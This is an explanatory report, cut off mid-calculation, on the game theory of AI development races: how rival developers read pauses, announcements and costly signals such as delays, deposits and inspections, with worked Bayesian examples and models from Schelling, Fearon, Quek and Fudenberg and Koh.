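# How AI races and visible incidents change what rivals believe about a developer's resolve

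## What is a developer's resolve, and how can rivals infer it?

In an AI race, companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and governments take part by backing companies, regulating them or running their own programmes. Several people who lead these companies say that building the technology too fast could end in catastrophe, yet they continue to build it, partly because of what they believe about one another. A developer has little to gain by holding back alone if it expects its rivals to press on regardless, but it may well hold back if it expects them to stop when it does. Developers can't observe their rivals' intentions directly, so they infer them from what rivals say, what they release, when they pause and how they behave after an accident.

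At a World Economic Forum session in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would take coordination. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis's estimate was five to ten. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

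Hassabis went further in a separate Davos interview. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, he said "I think so," according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed at least on minimum standards.

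The line "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world", from the joint session, has probably been misattributed to Amodei. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* credited him with it, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) repeat the attribution in *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theoretic study of AI races. Transcripts from the World Economic Forum, Digital Watch (*The Day After AGI*, 2026) and the newsletter A Letter a Day all attribute the line to Hassabis. The attribution matters little, since Amodei also said he wished for five to ten years.

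Hassabis said he would favour stopping if everyone else stopped. A developer like that decides based on what it expects its rivals to do. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, as did Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which reported on a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies said that competitive pressure prevents any single laboratory from slowing alone. The label doesn't quite fit, because in a strict prisoner's dilemma each player does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so beliefs about the other don't affect the choice. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish the two situations by the size of the danger. A firm continues regardless of its rival when the danger is small relative to the profit from going further, but when the danger is large, it wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

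Stopping alone is unattractive because, in the model, the current risk of disaster depends only on the frontier, meaning the most advanced level of technology that any developer has reached. A firm that stops by itself keeps the products it has already built, but competition from its rival reduces the profits from them, and the danger continues.

Whether a developer stops racing can depend on what it believes its rival will do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer values both sides stopping at 10, stopping alone at 0, and continuing to race at 8. If it thinks its rival will follow with probability p, stopping is worth 10p on average, which is more than 8 only when p is above 80%. A developer that is 70% sure its rival will follow therefore keeps racing, even though it would prefer that both stopped.

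### What rivals are trying to find out

Observers of the race tend to confuse three facts about a developer. One is its *ability* to continue, which depends on its money, chips, staff and working methods. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether an independent company could last until the revenue arrived, and he answered with revenue figures of about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. A competitor in the audience had good reason to raise its estimate of how long Anthropic could keep going, but it learned nothing about whether Anthropic would stop.

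*Resolve* is a developer's willingness to continue despite risk, cost or opposition. *Restraint* is its willingness to slow, stop or forgo an advantage, usually on condition that rivals do the same. A developer can have plenty of both. Amodei, for example, says he continues because others do, and would like to slow down if they slowed down too.

A developer's resolve is hard to infer while everyone is racing, because a developer that would stop if its rivals stopped behaves exactly like one that would never stop. Both hire, buy chips and release models. They differ only in what they would do if their rivals stopped, which has not happened yet.

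Economists call a player's private characteristics its *type*. The type that matters most here is the never-stopping developer, which continues whatever its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh, following an older literature, call this the "crazy type", though such a developer needn't be crazy in the everyday sense. It may think the danger is small, or that coming second is worse than a disaster. They use *perceived rationality* to mean the probability a developer assigns to its rival *not* being this type, and the results of their formal model depend on how high that probability is.

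Restraint also depends on who the rival is. Amodei was confident about a deal with Hassabis and doubtful about one with China, while Hassabis wanted the whole world to take part. Nonzero finds the same contrast in their earlier statements. Hassabis has long wanted an international research body for the last steps to human-level AI, while Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain a lasting advantage over authoritarian states. If those statements are sincere, Google DeepMind and a Chinese laboratory should reach different conclusions about Anthropic from the same evidence.

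### Signals and cheap talk

A *signal* is an observable act or event from which others infer a player's type. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) starts with a simple case. A sender sees how a coin landed and sends one of two messages to a receiver who didn't see it. If both want the receiver to guess correctly, they will eventually settle on a shared code, even if they begin without a common language.

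Rivals in a race lack that common interest. A developer that would never stop gains if others believe it would, because they may then slow down and let it pull ahead. It therefore has a motive to say whatever a sincere developer would say. A statement is *cheap talk* if it is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Hassabis's "I think so" is an example. As Nonzero pointed out at the time, it was easy to say because nobody expected the other players to agree any time soon. He may have been sincere, but a listener couldn't tell from the words alone.

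Rosenstock concludes that a declaration of good intent works as a signal only if it reliably goes together with the behaviour it describes. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim applied much the same test to Amodei, arguing that his policy proposals were too timid for the danger he described and that this mismatch made it easy to dismiss his warnings as hype or as an attempt to shape regulation in his favour. Actions that require a developer to give something up are harder to fake than words. Developers also can't choose which of their actions others will interpret, so a cancelled release can be a signal, and so can silence when others have spoken.

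### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how a developer can work out how much a rival's announcement should change its beliefs. Developer A thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival, B, would never stop and a 70% chance that B would stop if A did. A also believes that a developer willing to stop announces a pause 60% of the time, and that one that would never stop does so 20% of the time, for the publicity.

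Imagine 1,000 rivals like B. Of the 700 willing to stop, 420 announce a pause. Of the 300 that never stop, 60 do. So 60 of the 480 announcements come from never-stopping developers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(never-stopping, given an announcement) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 12.5%

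Among the 520 rivals that stay silent, 240 are never-stopping, so silence raises A's estimate from 30% to about 46%. If an announcement lowers the estimate, silence must raise it, because the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the 30% A started with.

Suppose A has the payoffs given earlier, assumes that a willing rival would follow if A stopped, and stops only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival is willing. A starts out 70% sure, so it races. An announcement raises this to 87.5%, and A stops. Silence lowers it to about 54%, which gives A more reason to race than it had at the start.

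How far A's estimate moves from 30% depends only on the ratio between the two announcement rates. At 60% and 20%, a willing developer is three times as likely to announce a pause as a never-stopping one. If the rates had been 6% and 2%, A would still have ended up at 12.5%. If never-stopping developers had also announced pauses 60% of the time, A would have learned nothing and stayed at 30%. Cheap talk is uninformative in this way when everyone has a reason to say the same thing.

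If outside inspectors could check whether a developer that claims to have paused really has, and this cut false announcements from 20% to 2%, only 6 never-stopping developers in the imaginary 1,000 would announce a pause, against 420 willing ones. The chance that an announcing rival is never-stopping would drop to about 1.4%, while the chance that a silent rival is never-stopping would rise to about 51%. Even if the burden of inspection deterred half of the willing developers from announcing, the chance that an announcing rival is never-stopping would be under 3%.

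### What a pause can mean

The example assumes that a pause can be explained only by sincerity or publicity, but real pauses have more possible explanations. In August 2026, after the leading laboratories had seemed to ease off for a few weeks, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* and wondered whether it was a breather or something more. He noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

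Anthropic offered a more definite case that autumn when it delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's explanation. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) before it trained the next generation. He called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

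On that account, the pause meant caution, the interpretation that gives a rival the best reason to slow down. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the pause if its progress on security by January fell short. That condition concerns Anthropic's own readiness, not what competitors do. This is decent evidence that the company will give up some time for safety, but weaker evidence that it would stop if others stopped.

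A developer may also pause because it has discovered a danger that its rivals' systems probably share. The rivals should then slow down whatever they think of the developer's character, because the discovery is evidence about the technology. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, so his statement did not give competitors this reason to slow down.

A pause caused by technical trouble or a shortage of computing power is evidence about a developer's ability rather than its resolve, and it ends when the problem is fixed. A developer whose training run has failed, or whose chips are late, has every incentive to describe the pause as prudence, and outsiders can struggle to tell the difference for weeks. A rival shouldn't slow down in response to such a pause in the hope that the developer will reciprocate. It might reasonably use the time to be more careful, but that depends on how it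 judges its own lead. Details around the pause help to tell these cases apart. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security teams, which fits caution better than a chip shortage. It also reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time.

A pause may also be a bid for favourable rules. Amodei paired the delay with proposals for federal legislation, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The Chinese edition of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, collects the suspicious readings. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that it used fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti observed that slowing down suits the laboratories' finances, because each new model costs more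 than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok, by contrast, argued that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate over AI rules is taking place in public, before a wary audience.

A call for legislation doesn't settle motive, because a sincere developer would also want a law. A law would bind the rivals it distrusts, whereas companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might be accused of running a cartel. It makes sense for a rival to look at the proposed rule. Supporting a rule that would bind Anthropic as tightly as everyone else is compatible with real restraint, but if the rule would mostly burden smaller competitors, the pause gives them no reason to slow down. Albergotti's point also supports both readings. A company that saves money when everyone slows has a selfish reason to keep its side of a bargain, but a never-stopping developer could also afford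 to stage a pause that pays for itself.

All these other explanations weaken the signal, even when nobody intends to deceive. In developer A's case, late chips and failed runs that are presented as caution might raise the share of never-stopping developers that announce a pause from 20% to 40%, while willing ones still announce one 60% of the time. After an announcement, the chance that the rival is never-stopping would then be about 22% instead of 12.5%. A would be about 78% sure that its rival is willing to pause, just short of the 80% it needs, so it would keep racing.

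## Which actions make a claim of resolve or restraint believable?

To be believed, a developer has to do something that an insincere developer would lose too much by copying. Most of the theory about how to do this comes from the Cold War, when governments were trying to convince each other that they would fight. It is mainly about resolve, and parts of it work less well for restraint.

### Giving up the freedom to choose

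In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can win by giving up options. One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but tells the seller he won't go above $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim has become true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits Schelling with a conceptual answer to how the United States could make believable threats of war after 1945 to defend interests all over the world.

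Schelling also explained how such commitments fail. The seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, since the third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A developer that promises its shareholders to halt at a certain level of danger has the same weakness, because the shareholders can release it from the promise when halting becomes expensive. A developer also stakes its reputation only if outsiders can see both the promise and what the developer then does.

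Another danger is that both sides commit themselves at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its sender once signed. If the letters cross, the two may be bound to incompatible prices, and no sale takes place. Two developers that each vow never to slow down, hoping to make the other give way, could get stuck like this even if both would have preferred to slow down together.

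### Sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist James Fearon compared two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A *sunk-cost signal* imposes an immediate loss that the sender can't recover. The usual example is mobilising troops. A *tied-hands signal* imposes a loss only if the sender later goes back on it. For example, a leader who threatens war in public and then backs down incurs an *audience cost*, the penalty voters and others impose for breaking a public commitment.

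Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, set out a simple version of this game. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, and the game runs as follows:

1. Each side learns how much it values the prize itself. It knows only the odds on how much the other side values it.
2. The defender chooses a signal of size s.
3. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
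4. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or gives way.

A defender keeps the prize if nobody attacks and gets nothing if it gives way. It is resolved if it values the prize enough to prefer fighting to giving way, and unresolved otherwise. A defender that sends a sunk-cost signal loses an amount s whatever happens, while one that sends a tied-hands signal loses s only if the challenger attacks and the defender gives way.

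Let F be the probability that a challenger would stay away if it were certain of a fight. An unresolved defender that copies a resolved one keeps the prize with probability F. A resolved defender that uses sunk costs to show its resolve must therefore spend at least F times the value an unresolved defender puts on the prize. At that level, an unresolved defender gains nothing by copying, so it spends nothing and the challenger can tell the two apart.

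Tying hands can also separate resolved defenders from unresolved ones, with less loss to the resolved defender. A resolved defender stakes so much reputation that an unresolved one wouldn't risk a bluff. The resolved defender doesn't lose that reputation, because it fights if the challenger attacks. This is why Fearon found that tying hands gives the sender a better result on average than sinking costs. In his pure versions of the two mechanisms, nobody bluffs.

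The drawback is that a large enough audience cost can make war more likely by changing what the sender will do. In one of Sawada and colleagues' illustrations, the prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender wins a war 60% of the time, and fighting takes 1.5 off its payoff. An unresolved defender that fights therefore loses 1.02 on average (0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5), but it will still fight if giving way would do more than 1.02 of damage to its reputation. Two-thirds of challengers stay away when they are certain of a fight, so tying its own hands is worth about 0.19 to an unresolved defender, compared with 0 if it gives way.

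We add two assumptions of our own, that half of all defenders are resolved and that any defender can stake that much reputation. With sunk costs, war breaks out only when a resolved defender meets one of the third of challengers who are not deterred, which happens 17% of the time. With tied hands, unresolved defenders fight too, so war breaks out 33% of the time. Even so, the defender's average payoff rises from about 0.78 with sunk costs to 1.15 with tied hands. A chief executive who assures investors that the company will never slow down is in a similar position to a defender with tied hands. The vow may discourage a rival from trying to outlast the company, but it makes slowing down harder if the rival races anyway.

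Real signals often combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops sinks money and also improves the chance of winning, which makes the sender more willing to fight. Bluffing is possible in his model, unlike in Fearon's. Building a data centre has a similar dual effect. A rival that sees one going up learns something about the developer's resolve, but it also faces a competitor now better able to race, whatever that competitor originally intended.

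### How large are audience costs?

The case for tied hands depends on audiences punishing leaders who break their word, and political scientists disagree about whether they do. Quek (2020) reports in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that this punishment, known as audience costs, was crucial in any of them, and it was hard to find a case in which it mattered much. One reply is that audience costs may matter without appearing in the historical record, because a leader who carries out a threat, or whose opponent gives in, is never punished.

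Survey experiments avoid that problem by using hypothetical broken promises. Researchers describe a crisis, vary whether the leader backs down, and ask respondents whether they approve. Many such studies find that citizens disapprove of leaders who back down. This result also holds reasonably well across countries. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States* repeated four experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found similar patterns.

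Survey respondents' disapproval of a leader who backs down from a threat doesn't establish that the leader would risk a war to avoid it. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated two reasons for disapproval: some respondents punish inconsistency, while others dislike the leader for having made a belligerent threat at all. Only the punishment for inconsistency gives a leader a reason to follow through, so adding the two together overstates how strongly a threat commits the leader. They also found that the penalty depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) points out that most experiments question citizens of the country making the threat, although the threat works only if people in the target country expect those citizens to punish a retreat.

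Audience costs probably do less to make restraint believable than to make resolve believable. *Backing out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found that the public punishes leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it, but less severely than leaders who threaten to fight and then don't. A developer that promises to pause and then carries on is breaking the kind of promise that drew the milder punishment. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment by Makito Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances believable as well as threats.

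All of this research concerns governments. A company answers to its staff, customers and investors, who may want different things. Staff might resign over a broken pause while investors welcome it. To judge whether a pledge binds a developer, a rival has to work out which group could hurt the company more and how long that group would stay angry. Sawada and colleagues' summary of the literature seems fair. They report good evidence that audience costs exist, but much thinner evidence that these costs are usually large enough to hold anyone to a commitment.

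### When reputation isn't enough

Tied-hands signals work badly when audience costs are small. In Sawada and colleagues' model, an unresolved defender then bluffs at least some of the time, so the signal leaves challengers in doubt. Some of them attack to test the defender, and a few of those face a resolved one, which makes war more likely than with sunk-cost signals.

Being able to create larger audience costs can harm a leader. Suppose the most a leader can stake is small. Resolved and unresolved leaders both stake the maximum, because anyone who stakes less looks unresolved. If that maximum doubles but is still too small to discourage bluffing, challengers learn nothing new, and an unresolved leader whose bluff fails loses twice as much. The increase helps only if it is large enough to deter some bluffers. By the same logic, a developer whose employees become slightly angrier about broken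 pledges could end up worse off, because its promises would be no more believable and breaking them would do it more harm.

Sawada and colleagues propose another way to signal resolve. Before a state knows how resolved it will be in a future crisis, it commits to a rule that assigns a burdensome action to each level of resolve. It remains free to fight or give way, but it gives up control over how it signals. Since the rule prevents an unresolved state from copying a resolved one, the least burdensome action available is enough, as long as it is visible and different from doing nothing.

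This can reverse the usual meaning of a costly action. If resolved defenders are the minority, the defender loses least on average under a rule that has the resolved ones take the costly action while the others do nothing. If resolved defenders are the majority, the defender loses least when the unresolved ones take the action, so doing nothing becomes the sign of resolve. The rule makes the defender better off than ordinary sunk costs do, without making war more likely. It is also better for the defender than tied hands when audience costs are too small to prevent bluffing, but large audience costs give the defender the best result.

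The rule is hard to enforce because a state that discovers it is unresolved has a strong incentive to ignore a rule that would reveal this. The paper suggests laws and automated systems, and cites the American DEFCON scale, which links levels of threat to set military preparations, as a partial precedent. It leaves for future research the question of rules that a state can override. A company has the same incentive and can usually rewrite its own policies, so a developer that wanted to use this method would probably need a law, or an outside body with the power to apply the rule against its wishes.

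### Two further ways to pay

Quek noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in two respects: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether its size depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four mechanisms. Fearon had named two, and Quek called the others *installment costs* and *reducible costs*. The examples below apply each mechanism to a developer that wants rivals to believe in its restraint.

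| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in an AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | A developer keeps a finished model off the market and loses the sales |
| Installment cost | Over time | No | A developer signs a contract it can't cancel to pay for years of outside inspections |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Yes | A developer publicly promises to stop if its rivals stop, and risks losing staff if it doesn't |
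| Reducible cost | At once, with money back if it keeps its word | Yes | A developer deposits money with a third party, which returns it if the developer pauses as promised |

The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. That decision comes close to a sunk cost, although the company gave selected partners access. The deposit is a variant of an idea that Patell and Guest discuss for governments.

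Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while maintaining it commits the sender to years of further spending. The signal is weaker if the sender can stop paying. For example, if a developer can cancel an inspection contract with a month's notice, a rival learns very little from the contract about what the developer will do next year.

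His examples of reducible costs are mostly signals of resolve. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but they will reduce its losses if war comes, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Large orders for chips and electricity work in much the same way in an AI race. A developer that has already paid for them can spend less to train its next model than one that hasn't, so its rivals have good reason to expect it to continue. A deposit that the developer gets back if it pauses has the opposite effect, because it gives the developer a reason to pause.

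To test the four mechanisms, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw only one mechanism and one cost, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat much more believable at 10 than at 0, but no more believable at 2. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2.

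This one experiment is too little evidence for a developer to conclude that small gestures are wasted unless it can get the money back by keeping its word. The participants were ordinary adults reading about unnamed countries, and they were told exactly what the signal cost and when X would recover it, which rivals in a real race seldom know. Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment by Quek, in which participants played the game themselves, senders with more at stake were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were no more likely to give way when senders did so.

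### A delay that separates two developers

A delay makes a claim of restraint believable if only a sincere developer would gain from it. In an example with invented numbers, a reputation for restraint is worth 10 to any developer, because its rivals then ease off. A sincere developer loses 6 by delaying its next model, since it values the safety work it does in the meantime. A developer that would never stop loses 14, more than the reputation is worth, because it sees the delay only as a shrinking lead.

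If rivals credit a developer with restraint only when it delays, the sincere developer gains 4 by delaying (10 − 6), while one that would never stop would lose 4 (10 − 14). Only the sincere developer therefore delays, so rivals can tell the two apart.

Rivals can tell the two developers apart only if the delay is the right length. Suppose these figures are for a ten-week delay and costs rise in proportion to its length. A five-week delay would cost the never-stopping developer only 7, so it would delay as well and rivals would learn nothing. A twenty-week delay would cost the sincere developer 12, so neither developer would delay. Only a delay of between about 7 and 17 weeks would let rivals tell the two apart.

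The least realistic assumption is probably that both developers value a reputation for restraint equally. A never-stopping developer may value it more, because it intends to overtake rivals that slow down. If the reputation is worth 20 to that developer, the delay must last more than 14 weeks to deter it from imitating the sincere one. If the reputation is worth more than about 23, no delay that the sincere developer would accept is long enough to distinguish the two. Patell and Guest make a similar objection to sunk costs as a signal of restraint between states, arguing that an aggressive state has more to gain from reassuring its adversaries than a restrained one does.

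The separation disappears if nobody can see whether the delay took place. A never-stopping developer could then announce a delay, keep training and gain the 10 without giving anything up, if rivals believed it. Rivals can work this out, so the announcement doesn't change their beliefs. The sincere developer then has no reason to give up 6 for a delay that won't improve its reputation, so it doesn't delay either.

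Partial visibility can make a delay believable if developers caught faking one are penalized. Suppose a fake delay is worth 10 to a developer if it goes undiscovered, and rivals discover it with probability q. If they do, the developer has no reputation for restraint and also loses customers and staff worth 10. Faking is then worth 10(1 − q) − 10q on average, which is negative when q is above 50%. Without the penalty, faking would be worth 10(1 − q), so a never-stopping developer would do it unless discovery were certain. Audience costs too small to make a bare promise believable may therefore still help when combined with some outside checking.

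### Secrecy and mixed messages

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), with case studies of military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. The report suggested measures including publicly committing to test models (tied hands), investing heavily in testing facilities (sunk costs), tracking the chips in data centres (installment costs) and investing in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs).

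CSET also listed licensing requirements for algorithms under sunk costs, though these fit the theory less well than some of its other examples. A government may reveal something about its own intentions by passing such a law, but a company reveals little by obeying it, because it has to comply whether or not it is sincere.

CSET warned that the openness a signal needs can conflict with privacy and security. In the invented delay, the developer would have to let someone see records of what its chips were doing to prove that it had stopped training, and those records could expose its methods to competitors or help thieves find its models. A developer that delays to tighten its security may find the delay especially hard to prove. CSET advised considering whether, how and through which channel to reveal something. Having an inspector examine the records and publish only a verdict would reveal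 far less than publishing the records.

Audiences also receive several signals at once. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that messages and actions from government and industry can be a powerful signal when coupled. When they conflict, they can cancel out. In the previous section's example, an announced pause cut the estimated chance that developer B would never stop from 30% to 12.5%. Suppose B also places a huge order for chips, and developers that would never stop are three times as likely to do this as those willing to stop. The estimate then returns to 30%, assuming the two actions are independent for each type of developer. B may have ordered the chips for safety research, but a rival that doesn't know this has no reason to ease off.

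## When does doubt about a rival keep both developers racing?

A developer uses a rival's signals to estimate the probability that the rival would stop if the developer did. Whether that probability is high enough to justify stopping depends on how much the developer would lose if the rival carried on, and on how soon a rival willing to stop would find out that the developer had. Fudenberg and Koh work out both effects in *Racing to Ruin* (revised August 2026), where they use "perceived rationality" for what they called "trust" in the July version.

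### Two firms and one danger

In the model, two identical firms develop a technology at the same steady speed, so a firm's level of technology equals the time it has spent racing. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's improves. Either firm can stop at any moment but can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh justify this assumption by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure.

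While either firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms know the *hazard*, the average rate at which disaster arrives. It depends only on the frontier until both firms stop, when it drops to zero.

The results describe *equilibria*, which are pairs of plans where neither firm would gain by changing its own plan if the other kept to its plan. A game can have several equilibria, and the theory then doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

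In the simplest case, each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is willing to stop. If a firm whose rival has already stopped continues for another moment, it raises all its future profits by a small percentage but takes a small chance of losing everything. It should continue while the percentage gain exceeds the chance of disaster, and stop when the two are equal. No equilibrium goes beyond the level of technology at which this happens for two firms running side by side.

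To see why, suppose two firms reach the ceiling together. If one stops, the other sees this immediately. A lone firm at the ceiling prefers to stop, so the second firm stops too. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will bring the benefits of a joint stop. The best it could hope for by continuing is that its rival stands still, and even then it would be better off stopping. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, because each can predict that the others will stop in turn.

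This ceiling can still be dangerously high. Perfect information about rivals ends the race, but competition can carry it well past the point where a firm without competitors would have stopped. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize, and both the prize and the share grow with the firm's technology. For one set of values, the ceiling is at about 3.5 units of time, while a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop at about 1.9. The hazard rises along the way, and the total chance of disaster is 78% before the ceiling, compared with 44% before the earlier stopping point.

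### When news arrives late

In practice, a developer can stop racing without its rivals knowing, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The *detection rate* is how quickly this news arrives, and the average delay is one divided by that rate. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

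The delay leaves the firm that stops first at a disadvantage for longer, so each firm wants the other to stop first. This makes the race a *war of attrition*, a contest that each side wants the other to end by giving way. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to explain how animals settle conflicts, and economists later used it to study how firms leave declining industries.

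To calculate what delay does, Fudenberg and Koh use a simplified race in which all the rates are constant:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, at which future profits lose value for the firm | r | 0.1 |
| Hazard while either firm is developing | λ | 1 |
| Own gain, the growth in a firm's profit from its own progress | α | 0.5 |
| Erosion, the fall in a firm's profit from its rival's progress | β | 0.25 |

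A hazard of 1 means that disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. Because the hazard is larger than the own gain, each firm would already like to stop if the other does too.

If both firms know the other is willing, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the detection rate is below rα / (λ − α + β), which is about 0.067 with these values. Detection would then take more than 15 units of time on average, or 15 times the average wait for a disaster. Delay alone is a weak reason to keep racing in this example, and a higher hazard makes it weaker. Even when detection is that slow, there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

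With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, though each firm may hold out for a while, hoping the other will stop first. At a detection rate of 10, measured against current profit, a firm gains about 0.6 by stopping second rather than first but loses about 7.5 for each unit of time that both race. Holding out for less than a tenth of a unit of time therefore cancels the whole advantage of stopping second. Faster detection reduces that advantage and shortens the wait.

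How long a party holds out also depends on how much it thinks winning is worth, and it may be unsure of that. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) studied a war of attrition in which the party that gives way receives 1, the party that outlasts it receives 1 plus its private benefit from winning, and both receive nothing if disaster comes before either gives way. They found that the contest is more likely to end peacefully when both parties have a more accurate idea of their own benefit. A party gives way sooner if it learns that winning is worth little to it, and holds out longer if it learns that winning is worth a lot. The first effect outweighs the second because the contest ends as soon as one party gives way.

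Higher stakes have the opposite effect, making it less likely that somebody gives way before disaster. Suppose each party's estimate of its own benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Sorokin and Winter's formula then gives an 84% chance that somebody gives way in time. If better information spreads the estimates out to between 0 and 1, with the same average, the chance rises to 87%. If the benefits then double, so the estimates run from 0 to 2, the chance falls to 79%.

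A small improvement in only one party's information also makes disaster less likely if the two parties start out alike, though by half as much as improving both parties' information. If they start out different, it can make disaster more likely. These results don't apply directly to AI developers, because in Sorokin and Winter's model one party can end the danger by giving way, while in an AI race the danger continues until the other developer stops too.

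### The rival that never stops

A willing developer may believe its rival is a never-stopping type. Fudenberg and Koh took this type from David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a study of an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor costs the established firm more than sharing the market with it. If everyone knows this, the firm won't fight the last competitor, because there are no later ones to deter. It therefore has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first.

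This changes if competitors think there is a small chance that the firm always fights. An ordinary firm would then fight an early competitor so that later ones would mistake it for a firm that always fights, and competitors that expect this stay away. If a competitor would gain as much by entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight, a 1% chance that the firm always fights is enough to keep everyone out until only six competitors remain.

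In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary firm profits when others mistake it for a fighter. But an AI developer that is willing to stop usually suffers when its rival thinks it will never stop, because the rival then sees no point in stopping either. In Cold War theories of resolve, by contrast, a country with a reputation for stubbornness can expect the other side to back down. Backing down from a crisis makes a country safer, but a developer that stops alone is still exposed to the disaster its rival may cause.

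Sorokin and Winter also include a type that never gives way, which they call the "wild type". They let its probability shrink towards zero and use it only to select one equilibrium when there are several. The type matters much more in *Racing to Ruin*, where doubt about the rival can by itself make disaster certain.

### What each choice is worth

Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm has probability p of being willing to stop, and otherwise never stops. A firm knows its own type but not its rival's. To find when a willing firm stops, they compare the values of a few simple plans, measured in multiples of the firm's current profit. Most of the formulas use the fact that an income stream that shrinks at a constant rate is worth one divided by that rate.

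If both firms race forever, a firm's profit grows with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The firm discounts the future and may lose everything at any moment. Racing forever is therefore worth:

R = 1 / (r + λ − α + β) = 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

A firm that stops beside a never-stopping rival gives up its own growth but still suffers the erosion and the danger:

S₀ = 1 / (r + λ + β) = 1 / 1.35 ≈ 0.74

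If both firms stop at once, the danger ends and profits stay constant. The firm discounts these profits at r = 0.1, so a joint stop is worth 1/r = 10.

A firm that stops first beside a willing rival starts in the same bad position as one beside a never-stopping rival, but moves to the safe outcome when the rival learns of the stop. With a detection rate ω of 0.5, stopping first is worth:

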